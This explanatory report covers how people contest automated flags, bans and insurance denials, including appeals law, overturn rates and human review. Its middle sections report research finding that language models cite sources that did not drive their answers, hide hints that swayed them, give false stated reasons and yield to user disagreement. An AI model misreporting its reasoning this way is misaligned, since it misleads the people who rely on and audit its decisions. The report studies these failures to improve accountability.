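A language model can write a convincing record for a post that does not exist. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), which reviews research on chatbots that show their sources, notes that their citations can misrepresent the original or point to sources that cannot be found. The firm's simplest safeguard is to search the stored post for the quoted words, which takes a few lines of code and no further use of the model.

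A quotation can match the source exactly and still not support the claim. If Owen had written "My dad used to shout, 'Dave, if you block my drive one more time I'll kill you'", the quotation would pass an exact-match check, but the flag would still be wrong. A person or a different model therefore also has to check whether the passage supports the claim. This check works best if the reviewer sees the passage, its context and the rule but not the original verdict, which might sway them.

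The remaining checks are experiments on the software. The firm reruns the assessment once with the post removed from Owen's file and once on the post alone, with its context. Together, the results show what role the post played.

| Without the passage | With only the passage | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No flag | Flag | The passage produced the flag |
| Flag | Flag | The passage is enough, but so is something else that the record should list |
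| No flag | No flag | The passage matters only in combination with other material |
| Flag | No flag | Something else produced the flag, and the record is misleading |

A model's answers can vary from run to run, so one rerun proves little. Removing any post may also change the result, so the firm should compare the effect of removing Owen's post with that of removing an unrelated post of similar length. If Owen had written two threatening posts, removing only one would leave the flag in place, so each would look irrelevant unless the firm also tried removing both together.

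The extra computation is modest if the firm tests only the people the system flagged. In the first section's example, fifteen extra runs for each of the 59,450 flagged people would total about 890,000, adding roughly 9% to the ten million assessments the system has already made.

The entry on what would change the result also has to come from an experiment, because models are bad at predicting their own behaviour. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had seven language models make simple predictions, such as whether someone of a given age and education earned more than $50,000. They then asked each model to alter the case so that it would predict the opposite, and tested the altered case in a fresh session. On the income data, about 97% of the alterations changed the prediction, but they were usually much larger than necessary. When asked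 to alter a cheaper house so that it would predict a value over $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 made the house as large as the data allowed in 46% of cases. When the team asked for the smallest change that would work, only 36% of the income alterations changed the prediction.

Such an answer could make Owen lose a good case. If the model wrote that an apology would have cleared him, he might spend a week looking for one, although a rerun would have shown that an apology made no difference. The models in the study are now more than a year old, but the more capable ones did no better than the weaker ones, so it would be risky to assume that newer models have solved the problem.

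### Citations and reasons that did not drive the output

A citation can be correct without being faithful. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) defines a citation as faithful if the answer depended on the cited document. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can state this and then cite any document that supports it, even if that document played no part in producing the answer.

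Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured how easily a small edit to a passage can change which source a model cites. They gave a small language model a question and five passages, and had it cite one passage for each sentence of its answer. They then copied four words of the answer into a passage the model had not cited, and asked again. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After they pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary.

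Between 9% and 15% of the citations moved to the doctored passage on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, compared with 3% on a set drawn from the web. Three versions of the model given extra training that rewarded correct answers did about as badly, so a system can get better at finding answers without getting better at showing where they came from. The test may overstate the problem a little, because the pasted words sometimes make the doctored passage appear to state part of the answer. All four models were small. But a screening firm's software may have to pick one post out of thousands, many with similar wording, and a removal test would catch a wrong pick.

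Stated reasoning has a similar weakness. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing for this by changing one thing in the input and, if the decision changes, checking whether the explanation mentions what was altered. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran an experiment of this kind on 12 reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Young gave them 498 multiple-choice questions and added hints that pointed to a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, its reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Earlier tests had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

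In Owen's case, the hint might be a note in his file that another club had turned him down. The software could rely on the note but write a paragraph about the post. Young's results suggest that a model's thinking text is more likely to reveal such an influence than its final answer. A keyword search found an acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the models' thinking texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. A firm that records only the final answer therefore loses useful evidence, and it should also store the thinking text if the supplier provides it. The exact percentages are uncertain, because when Young applied three methods of counting acknowledgments to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by almost 13 percentage points.

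A model may also give reasons that are plainly false. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open models to choose between possible answers to quiz questions, such as films, and to name what was missing from a rejected answer's profile. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the profile contained the fact that the model had called missing. A firm could catch many of these errors with a text search.

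When the fact was actually missing, Rastogi added a sentence that supplied it and asked again. In one group of three models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, so the stated reasons seemed to have some influence. But the effect was not clear in a second group of models, or when the first group had six options instead of four. In the six-option test, even an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the profile criticized in the model's stated reason than when he added it to another profile. A firm that reran Owen's case with the missing reply, but not also with an irrelevant one, could easily misread the result.

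### Whether the cause of a flag matters

People disagree about how much harm an unfaithful record does. Suppose the software really flagged Owen because an old post mentioned a stay in a psychiatric hospital, and it cited the parking post only afterwards. He sends in the screenshot, the firm sets the parking post aside, and the next run flags him again with a different quotation. In this respect the record has left him worse off than a bare score would have, because he thought he knew why he had been flagged and so disputed the wrong evidence. EU law seems to support this objection, since the CJEU requires companies to explain the principles they "actually applied".

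The opposing argument is that whether the post was a threat does not depend on why the software flagged it. A teacher who searches a pupil's bag out of dislike may still find the stolen phone. Appeal courts generally examine the reasons in a judgment and do not try to reconstruct the judge's thinking. On this view, Owen can test the evidence he is shown without knowing how the model works internally, which neither he nor the firm is likely to understand anyway.

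In an individual case, a firm can meet most of the objection by agreeing to rely only on the evidence in the record. That evidence must be enough to justify the flag on its own. If Owen refutes it, the firm must withdraw the flag, even if the software would flag him again. Any new accusation would need its own record, and someone would have to explicitly decide to bring it. The mention of the hospital could count against him only if the firm was willing to record it as a reason.

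Such a commitment does not protect people from selective attention. The software might search more thoroughly when an applicant has a foreign name and cite a genuine threat each time it finds one. Every record would pass every check, while applicants with other names who had posted the same things would not be flagged. As with credit notices, people could detect this only by comparing many applicants or rerunning the same files under different names. The true cause of a flag therefore matters most to someone looking for discrimination. A person in Owen's position can often win without knowing it.

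### Calculating the judgment from arguments

Some researchers have tried to avoid the problem by making the stated reasons determine the result. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, use a language model to write arguments for and against a claim, and then to rate each argument's strength between 0 and 1. A fixed formula, rather than the model, gives the verdict by combining the ratings into a score, and the claim counts as true if the score is above 0.5. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) also recommends using a language model to propose arguments and a separate formal program to weigh them.

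The formula is called DF-QuAD, short for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate. It first combines all the arguments on the same side. For attacks with strengths a₁, a₂ and so on, the combined strength is

A = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…

and the supporting arguments combine into S in the same way. The claim starts with a base score b, which then moves towards 1 if the support is stronger and towards 0 if the attacks are:

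- if S > A, score = b + (1 − b)(S − A)
- if A > S, score = b − b(A − S)
- if S = A, score = b

A model assesses the claim that Owen's post was a threat, starting from a neutral base score of 0.5. It rates the supporting argument, that Owen told a named person he would kill him, at 0.8, and the opposing argument, that the phrase is a common exaggeration, at 0.6. The score is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.6, so the firm flags him. Owen then adds that the person he named, Dave, is his brother and replied with a joke. The model rates this argument at 0.7. The two opposing arguments now have a combined strength of 1 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.88, which is greater than the supporting argument's 0.8. The new score is 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.88 − 0.8) = 0.46, so the firm removes the flag.

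Owen can see exactly why he won, and he could have worked out beforehand that any new argument stronger than 0.5 would be enough. Freedman and colleagues also prove that strengthening an argument against a claim can never raise the claim's score. An ordinary chatbot has no such guarantee and may become more confident in response to a good objection.

But the result depends heavily on the ratings. If the model had rated the supporting argument at 0.9, the score would have been 0.51 even after Owen's objection. In the researchers' example, a user reverses the verdict by lowering the strength of a poorly reasoned attack from 0.9 to 0.5. Letting users change ratings is reasonable when they are checking a claim out of curiosity, but in a dispute between Owen and the club, someone other than Owen has to rate his argument.

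The formula also treats every argument as independent. If Owen had no screenshot and submitted two weak objections rated at 0.3 each, the combined attack would be 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.804, just enough to clear him. The two could be the same objection in different words, so the firm would have to merge duplicates before running the calculation.

Freedman and colleagues tested the design on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. The table gives the percentage of claims that GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, judged correctly with one argument on each side. For comparison, it also gives results for chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step in ordinary text.

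| Method | Common misconceptions | Strategic reasoning | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 79 | 75 | 72 |
| Arguments, with the model's own estimate as base score | 81 | 74 | 71 |
| Arguments, with a neutral base score of 0.5 | 74 | 66 | 62 |

The design matches the accuracy of ordinary reasoning only when the model first rates the claim itself. That rating becomes the base score, which brings back an unexplained judgment. When the score depends only on the visible arguments, as in Owen's example, accuracy falls by 5 to 10 percentage points. The researchers call the arguments a faithful explanation of the output. The arguments do explain how the output was calculated from the ratings, but nothing in the record explains the ratings themselves, such as why the model gave the threat 0.8 rather than 0.6.

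Later versions make the arguments easier to change. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a website where users can change an argument's strength with a slider, add their own arguments and upload documents for the model to draw on. The site generates at most two layers of arguments to avoid overwhelming users.

If Owen succeeded with these tools, only his own case would change, and the software could make the same mistake about the next person who joked with a brother. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) describes ArgEval, a system that works from a shared set of general arguments, so that a correction in one case carries over to others. The team tested it on treatment recommendations for an aggressive brain tumour, using 360 invented patients and nine treatments. They chose one patient for whom the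 system had ranked two unsuitable treatments too highly, then adjusted the strengths of some arguments and clarified two descriptions. Across all the patients, the share of recommendations that matched rules reviewed by a cancer specialist rose from 80% to 88%.

The result is promising, but the same model had also reached 88% when the researchers simply asked it about each treatment. The researchers, who knew how the system worked, also made the correction themselves. Bad corrections to a shared set of arguments carry over to other people, as good ones do, so a firm could not let Owen edit it directly.

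### How people use evidence and explanations

An evidence record helps only if somebody reads it, and people often don't check the sources that AI systems give them. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a study in which users of several chatbots rarely looked at the references. ChatGPT users looked most often, but they hovered over only about 22% of references and clicked on about 12%. They were still satisfied with the answers.

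Putting the evidence in front of people helps them check it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people decide whether to rely on an AI system's verdicts about factual claims. Participants could click to open two evidence documents in the same window, and 64% opened both for every claim. In earlier studies with links to outside pages, only 10% to 28% of people clicked. Even so, participants in the 2026 study followed the system's advice 36% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 73% when it was right. Those who also got a written explanation opened fewer documents.

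Explanations can do harm. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to check answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from news articles about science. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could consult the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third read a second AI's explanation of why the answer was right or wrong.

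| What participants saw | Answers accepted | Judgments that were correct | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 71.5% | 85.7% | 46 |
| Three paragraphs | 64.7% | 83.1% | 33 |
| AI explanation | 86.5% | 80.8% | 25 |

The groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but people who read the AI explanation accepted far too many answers and missed many more of the wrong ones. This matters for flags because most of them can be wrong when violations are rare. A club secretary who reads a fluent paragraph on why Owen's post is a threat will probably agree with it. The record should therefore open with the post and its context, and keep the model's reasoning hidden until the reader clicks a button.

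Diagrams of the reasoning help in some cases. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Graphionale*, compared written explanations with maps of the same arguments in a study of 204 people. On verbal problems, the maps made people better at judging when to trust the AI, especially on hard questions, but people found them more tiring and less satisfying. On visual problems, the written explanations worked better but were more tiring and less satisfying. A firm that chose the format users preferred would therefore have picked the less effective one for both kinds of problem. In the team's earlier design sessions, participants complained about maps with too many boxes, and one suggested three or four layers with three to five boxes in each.

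In all these experiments, participants checked material unrelated to their own lives. Owen has a strong reason to read every line and knows who Dave is, so he would probably use a record better than they did, though a frightened person with poor English might not. The results apply more directly to the club secretary, who has forty applications to get through and loses nothing if Owen goes elsewhere.

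### Privacy, secrecy and evasion

Owen's record contains other people's words. He has already seen what Dave wrote in the group, so showing it to him does little harm, but Dave never agreed to let a football club read it. The firm could give the club only the lines relevant to the flag. If a neighbour had reported the post, the record could also expose the neighbour to someone who may really be violent. The firm can leave the complaint out, because the post itself is the evidence. But if the evidence is a private message that only one person could have received, showing it to Owen would reveal who reported it, so somebody independent may have to read it on his behalf.

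Trade secrets are less of an obstacle than companies may suggest. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) distinguishes opacity caused by a model's complexity from opacity caused by a company's decision to withhold details. Owen's record largely avoids both, because he can dispute the meaning of his post without seeing the model's internal numbers. The supplier may have a better claim to keep its detailed instructions secret, which EU courts would weigh case by case.

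Where explaining each decision is not feasible, Abiri suggests substitutes such as short letters with reasons in plain language and a predictable way to get a second look. These would be better than silence, but a letter that said only "threatening language" would help Owen as little as the reason codes helped Elena, the loan applicant whose file included another woman's late payment.

Evasion is a more serious worry. A man who really does threaten people could read the entry on what would change the result and learn to have a friend post a joke under each threat. The firm could show that entry only to its own reviewers. Owen would still see that the archive held no replies, so he would know to look for Dave's reply.

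People can also invent evidence in their own defence, and fake screenshots are quick to make. The firm should therefore look for the original of Owen's screenshot, as it does for its own quotations, for instance by asking him for a link to the thread or asking Dave to confirm the reply. It should not leave this check to a language model alone, because some models change their answers when a user disagrees, whether or not the user is right.

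## Appeals: who uses them and what reversal rates show

Owen's screenshot can clear him only if he has somewhere to send it. Organisations that judge millions of people mostly handle objections in bulk, through a standard notice, a web form and a short reply. Many publish their overturn rate, the share of decided appeals that end in reversal. This rate is a poor measure of how often the original decisions were wrong, because it depends heavily on who appeals.

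### From notice to outcome

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has some of the most detailed rules for bulk appeals. It has applied to online platforms generally since February 2024. Suppose Ines posts a screenshot of a threat she received, and a social network's software removes it and suspends her account for threatening someone. Under Article 17, the company must send her a statement of reasons that includes the rule she supposedly broke, the facts behind the decision, any use of automation, and how she can challenge the result.

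Article 20 gives Ines at least six months to complain to the company, online and free of charge. She fills in a form and eventually gets either her account back or a refusal with reasons. Software may sort complaints or suggest answers, but the company may not decide a complaint solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise. The article does not specify how closely staff must look at each case, and it exempts small companies.

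The limit on automation covers complaints but not the original decisions. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Drecksler's *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the region, 41% fewer than in October 2024. Most people whose videos TikTok removes therefore get their first chance of human review by complaining.

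Users across all platforms appealed 165 million decisions in the DSA's first two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The Commission does not separate automated decisions from human ones. Companies also count in different ways. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, reports that it approved 42% of users' appeals in the second half of 2025, but the figure is 47% without duplicates, which made up 10% of all appeals.

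A right to appeal is worth little if users cannot explain why the decision was wrong. According to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, the Commission reached a preliminary finding in October 2025 that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, did not offer a lawful way to challenge moderation decisions. One of its objections was that users apparently could not add explanations or evidence to their appeals. Ines could not use such a form to explain that she was the person being threatened.

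### Outside dispute bodies

Article 21 lets Ines take her case to an independent body certified by a national regulator. She pays little or nothing, because the platform covers the costs, but the platform does not have to follow the decision. Nine such bodies now exist in eight countries, according to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues.

Appeals Centre Europe, one of the busiest appeals bodies, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). About half were within its remit. The centre asks the platform for the disputed post, and if the platform doesn't provide it within 30 days, the centre can decide in the user's favour by default.

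| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned after reading the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld after reading the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Decided for the user by default | 7,378 | 72% |

Users therefore formally won 88% of the decisions, but only 59% of those in which the centre saw the post. Many of these disputes were about posts that someone had reported and the platform had left up. The centre overturned 63% of the decisions it reviewed in that group, compared with 52% of removals.

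The process has largely failed for account bans. More than 5,000 eligible disputes concerned a ban, but by the end of March the centre had received the content for fewer than 150 of them. Meta supplied it in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases, according to MyJoyOnline. The centre overturned about 35% of the bans it could review. That rate may not be typical of the rest, because the platforms influenced which cases the centre saw, if only through which posts they could find.

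A user who wins a dispute with a reasoned decision may still see no change. User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, found that TikTok ended up treating the content as it had recommended in almost 90% of cases, and Meta in around 13%. Complainants got what they wanted 69% of the time at TikTok and less than 7% at Meta. Eder and colleagues, who report these figures, have an interest in them because they work for User Rights and for a company that sells moderation software, but the gap between the two platforms is too wide to dismiss for that reason.

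### The child-exploitation bans on Facebook and Instagram

Since 2025, many people have complained that Meta banned them for child sexual exploitation over unrelated posts. By the time the BBC published *Angry, confused and worried about police*, more than 500 people had contacted it about Meta bans, many of them for child exploitation, and over 36,000 had signed a petition. Meta admitted to a problem with bans of Facebook groups but denied a wider one.

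A former teacher from London, whom the BBC calls Ryan, lost his Instagram account in May 2025 and spent a month appealing. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked the case in June and confirmed the ban. At the end of July, Instagram restored the account and told him he had done nothing wrong. Hours after the BBC asked Meta's press office about him, Meta banned him again, this time on Facebook too. A 21-year-old woman in Texas got her account back about seven hours after the BBC raised her case, with no explanation. She does not know which post caused the ban, but wonders if it was a photo of her and a friend of the same age in bikini tops.

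Nobody outside Meta knows how many of these bans were wrong. Some people who complain will be guilty, and many innocent people may have said nothing because the accusation is so shameful. In July 2025 Meta said it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and images relating to children. A 1% error rate would mean 6,350 wrongful removals.

The usual outside routes mostly do not help these users. Appeals Centre Europe does not take disputes about child sexual abuse material. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation, cannot hear users' appeals against account bans. When Meta referred a ban for threats against a journalist to the Board, the Board received more than 750 public comments, many from people who said Meta had wrongly accused them of child exploitation. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) upheld that ban but criticised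 appeals that "run the same decision through the same automated process". The Board wants users to be able to give reasons in writing, and companies to publish how many accounts they ban for a single violation and under which rule.

Similar complaints continued into autumn 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on Canadian news reports, Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile in September. Meta closed her appeal within minutes, and she could reach only chatbots. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Metas Willkür unterworfen* that Meta is still banning people and organisations without clear reasons, and that critics accuse it of censorship because the bans often affect queer and progressive accounts.

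### Bans by AI companies

People can also lose an account for what they type to a chatbot. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes counts of its bans, but comparable figures from other AI companies are hard to find. The table combines Anthropic (2025), its later report on the second half of 2025, and *System Trust and Reporting* (Anthropic, 2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Overturned | Share of appeals | Share of bans |
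|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% | 0.37% |

The ban counts in Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* cover more than automated judgments of conversations. They combine bans made for several reasons, including opening an account from a country the company does not serve, and do not show how many bans software imposed alone. Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, perhaps because of a wave of fake accounts, but the figures do not show the cause. The overturn rate may have risen because the company made more mistakes, its reviewers became more generous, or more innocent people appealed.

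Even if reviewers decided every appeal in early 2026 correctly, the number of wrong bans could be anywhere from about 42,000 to more than 1.2 million. It was about 42,000 if every wrongly banned person appealed. If wrongly banned people were just as likely to appeal as other banned people, about 11% of all bans were wrong, which is 1.2 million. If they were less likely to appeal, the number was higher.

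Banned chatbot users may also have weaker rights than Ines. Articles 20 and 21 cover services that spread users' content to the public, and a chatbot does not do this with private conversations. Anthropic publishes DSA reports only for the website features it considers covered.

### Medicare Advantage: few appeals, most of them successful

Medicare Advantage (MA) is the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. Its insurers often require prior authorization, which means a doctor must get approval before the insurer will pay for a treatment. In 2024, insurers decided nearly 53 million such requests and denied 4.1 million in full or in part, according to the American Hospital Association's *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024* (2026).

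Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of Medicare Advantage prior authorization denials in 2024, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part (KFF, *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*). That is roughly 470,000 appeals and 380,000 full or partial reversals, while about 3.6 million denials went unchallenged. The share appealed has grown from 7.5% in 2019, but it is still small for decisions about medical care.

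KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the largest insurers reversed 67% of the Medicare Advantage denials that people appealed in 2025. The rate ranged from 40% at Kaiser Permanente to more than 90% at Centene. The 67% figure covers only standard, non-urgent requests to the largest insurers and weights each insurer by its number of members, so the drop from the earlier 80.7% may not be a real decline.

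Neither set of figures separates denials by software from denials by staff. A reversal also does not prove that the first decision was careless. If a doctor forgets to attach a scan, the insurer may reasonably deny the treatment, then approve it when the scan arrives. The insurer misjudged the patient, who needed the treatment all along, but a better model would not have prevented the error.

Overturn rates also depend on whether denials that insurers uphold go to outside review. In Medicare Advantage, an independent reviewer automatically checks them. Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, and plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplace have no such automatic check. Medicaid insurers reversed only 47% of appealed denials, and marketplace insurers 43%. The health department's inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers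 read appeals more carefully. If so, their higher rate partly reflects a better appeals process.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

In the first section's example, software assessed ten million people and flagged 59,450, of whom 49,950 had done nothing wrong. Suppose 10% of the wrongly flagged people appeal, along with 2% of the rightly flagged. That makes 4,995 justified appeals and 190 unjustified ones. A reviewer who decides every appeal correctly overturns 4,995 of the 5,185, or about 96%, but the other 44,955 false flags stand because nobody appealed them.

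The general formula for a perfect reviewer uses q for the share of flags that are false, i for the share of innocent people who appeal and g for the share of guilty people who do:

overturn rate = i·q / (i·q + g·(1 − q))

The overturn rate equals q only if innocent and guilty people are equally likely to appeal. No one can check this from the appeals alone. The table compares the original case with three others that all have an overturn rate of 19%.

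| Situation | Flags that are false | Appeals | Overturned | Overturn rate | False flags left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 84% | 5,185 | 4,995 | 96% | 44,955 |
| 2% of the innocent and 45% of the guilty appeal | 84% | 5,274 | 999 | 19% | 48,951 |
| Original appeals, but the reviewer spots only one false flag in five | 84% | 5,185 | 999 | 19% | 48,951 |
| Original appeal rates, but a million people broke the rule | 4.5% | 23,500 | 4,500 | 19% | 40,500 |

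A company could present a 19% reversal rate as proof that its software is mostly right, but the claim would be true only in the last row. Spammers who appeal automatically can produce the result in the second row, and a reviewer who defers to the software can produce the one in the third. A high reversal rate can also mislead. If nine in ten flags are right but people who were flagged correctly almost never appeal, nearly all appeals will succeed, and critics may conclude that the software is nearly always wrong.

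Real platforms show a gap of this kind. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the precision of its content removals at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, yet Appeals Centre Europe overturned 55% of the Facebook removals it reviewed. Both figures could be right. At 90% precision, about 100 of every 1,000 removals would be wrong. For 55% of the removals it reviewed to be wrong, the centre would have to receive wrong removals at about 11 times the rate of right ones, which is plausible given the effort a dispute takes. But Meta measured its own precision, and the centre may interpret Meta's rules differently.

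Meta's figures do not cover account bans. The company says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted, but on 200 billion posts, that could still mean up to 200 million mistakes in three months. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in late 2025.

TikTok says that 97.6% of its automated decisions proved correct in the second half of 2025, according to Social Media Today. This is one of the few figures that cover automated decisions alone. If the same accuracy held for TikTok's automated removals in the EU in early 2026, about 2.3 million of them were wrong. A company has to check a random sample of its decisions, including those nobody disputed, to learn the true number.

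### Who appeals

Little research covers who appeals automated assessments, so nobody can estimate i and g with confidence. The evidence on why people don't appeal is better. Sunknowledge's *Medicare Advantage Prior Authorizations Surge Amid New CMS Rules and Legislative Reforms*, from a company that sells billing services to doctors, cites a KFF survey in which many people did not know how to file an appeal. Others know how but give up. In the Federal Trade Commission's credit-report study, half of the people who were still dissatisfied planned to do so.

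Awareness and organisation seem to strongly affect how many people appeal. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025. The centre had added Instagram and account bans to its remit in between, and it credits user groups for the record month. The platforms' decisions are very unlikely to have become nine times worse. Language may also affect who appeals, since users have to fill in the centre's forms in one of seven languages, which exclude Greek, Romanian and many others.

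Connections also help. The woman in Texas had the BBC's help, and in the Oversight Board's case the threatened journalist got Meta to act only by contacting employees she knew. People without such help may have equally good cases. The sick, the poor and people who read the local language badly probably appeal less often. If so, software that errs most often about them would look more accurate than it is. This remains a guess until decision-makers publish appeal rates by group.

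### Four models of private contestation

Legal systems have dealt with mass disputes between people and companies before. The legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban derive four models of contestation and study an example of each: US rules on credit card bills, US rules on online copyright claims, the EU's "right to be forgotten" by search engines, and the GDPR's right to contest automated decisions. The examples differ in how much of the procedure the law specifies and how clearly it defines a wrong result. Who bears the loss in the meantime also matters to someone waiting for an answer.

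| Law | How a person objects | While the dispute runs | What counts as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Credit Billing Act | Writes to the card company within 60 days of the bill | She need not pay the disputed amount | A billing error from a list, such as a charge she did not make |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act | Sends the platform a counter-notice | Her post stays down, usually for 10 to 14 working days | A mistaken claim under copyright law |
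| Right to be forgotten | Asks the search engine to remove a link from results for her name | The link stays up | Her privacy outweighs the public's interest in the link |
| GDPR Article 22 | Contests the decision with whoever made it | The decision usually stands | The law does not specify |

The credit card model favours the individual most. The card company must check the dispute against a list of errors by a deadline, and it cannot collect the disputed money until it has answered. The copyright model also has a detailed procedure, but the uploader has to declare under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake and accept that she can be sued. An amateur musician with a good case might reasonably decide not to contest the removal.

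As in the copyright model, a banned user loses everything at once and then waits, but without a firm timetable. A platform cannot copy the credit card rule and leave every accused account running, because some of these users are threatening others. It could still reduce the harm caused by waiting. Anthropic lets users banned for breaking its usage policy log in to export their data, whereas many of the Meta users who wrote to the Oversight Board said they could not download theirs. For less dangerous violations, a platform could make the account read-only until someone decides the appeal.

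### The case for appeals, and who does the work

Kaminski and Urban see merit in a right to contest AI decisions, including those of private companies. One argument for it is dignity. Someone accused of abusing children should be able to answer the accusation, even if the company would eventually have found the mistake without hearing from her. Appeals also bring in facts that are not in the file. Nobody at a screening firm could have learned that Dave was Owen's brother, however many times they reread the post.

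The main argument against relying on appeals is that they make the victims do the work of correcting errors. At ten minutes a case, the decision-maker's staff would spend about 860 hours on the 5,185 appeals in the example, about 9,000 fewer than the 9,900 hours needed to read all 59,450 flagged cases. But if each person who appeals spends two hours working out what happened and writing the appeal, they spend 10,370 hours in total, more than staff would have needed to read every flagged case. If all 49,950 wrongly flagged people appealed, they would spend about 100,000 hours.

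The dignity argument survives this objection, but it supports giving people a hearing without making them ask for one. The argument from private facts applies only where such facts matter. Ines's post itself shows that she received the threat, so a moderator could have cleared her without hearing from her, whereas Owen had to supply his brother's reply. A decision-maker that used staff for the first kind of case and appeals for the second would correct far more errors than one that relied on appeals alone. Suppose staff read every flagged case and could recognise 80% of the false flags from the file alone. They would clear 39,960 people before anyone appealed. If 10% of the other 9,990 then appealed successfully, 8,991 false flags would remain instead of 44,955.

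## Who reviews the appeal: people and second models

The last example assumed that staff could recognise 80% of the false flags they read. Real reviewers may do much worse, and a reviewer who always confirms the software's decision corrects no errors. The value of a legal right to human intervention therefore depends on how well reviewers do their work. Some decision-makers will want to use a second language model instead, which costs far less but may make the same mistakes as the first.

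### Authority, time, information and freedom to disagree

Suppose a moderator, Tomas, handles the appeal of Ines, whose account was suspended after she posted a threat she had received. He can review it properly only if he has the authority to restore her account, enough time to read the post and her explanation, and more information than the software's verdict. He must also be able to disagree with the software without being penalized.

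Under the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, reviewers need the power to change the decision, training in the system's limits, and access to both the data the system used and anything the person sends in. Spot checks do not count, because the person must be able to ask for the review. The guidance sets no minimum time per case and does not mention pressure from managers.

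That pressure can be hard to see from outside. If Tomas has to justify every reversal in writing but can confirm a suspension with one click, he will probably confirm more of them. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that a UnitedHealth subsidiary had set its case managers a target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length its software predicted. UnitedHealth said the tool was only a guide and did not make coverage decisions, but an employee with that target has little room to depart from its prediction.

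A company can test its reviewers by mixing in cases whose answers it already knows. If Tomas unknowingly receives 50 flags that several experts have agreed are false, and he clears 40, he catches about 80% of false flags. With only 50 cases, his true rate could be from about 67% to 89%, but the test is still better evidence of his accuracy than how often he agrees with the software.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

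In March 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 payment claims over two months in 2022. According to internal documents, they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software called PxDx checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on Cigna's list for that procedure. If it was not, a doctor could sign the denial in a batch without opening the patient's file.

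At that speed, all 300,000 denials took about 100 hours. Spending ten minutes on each would have taken 50,000 hours, which is roughly 170 doctors' full-time work for the two months. Cigna's doctors presumably had the authority to approve a claim, but they didn't have the time or information to find a reason to.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple sorting tool, without AI, that helped it pay doctors faster for common, low-cost procedures. It also said that nobody was denied care, because the check happened after treatment. This defence has some merit because comparing two codes takes no medical judgment. But the patient may still have to pay the bill, and a doctor who ordered a test for an unusual reason might have been right to do so, which a reviewer could discover only by reading the file.

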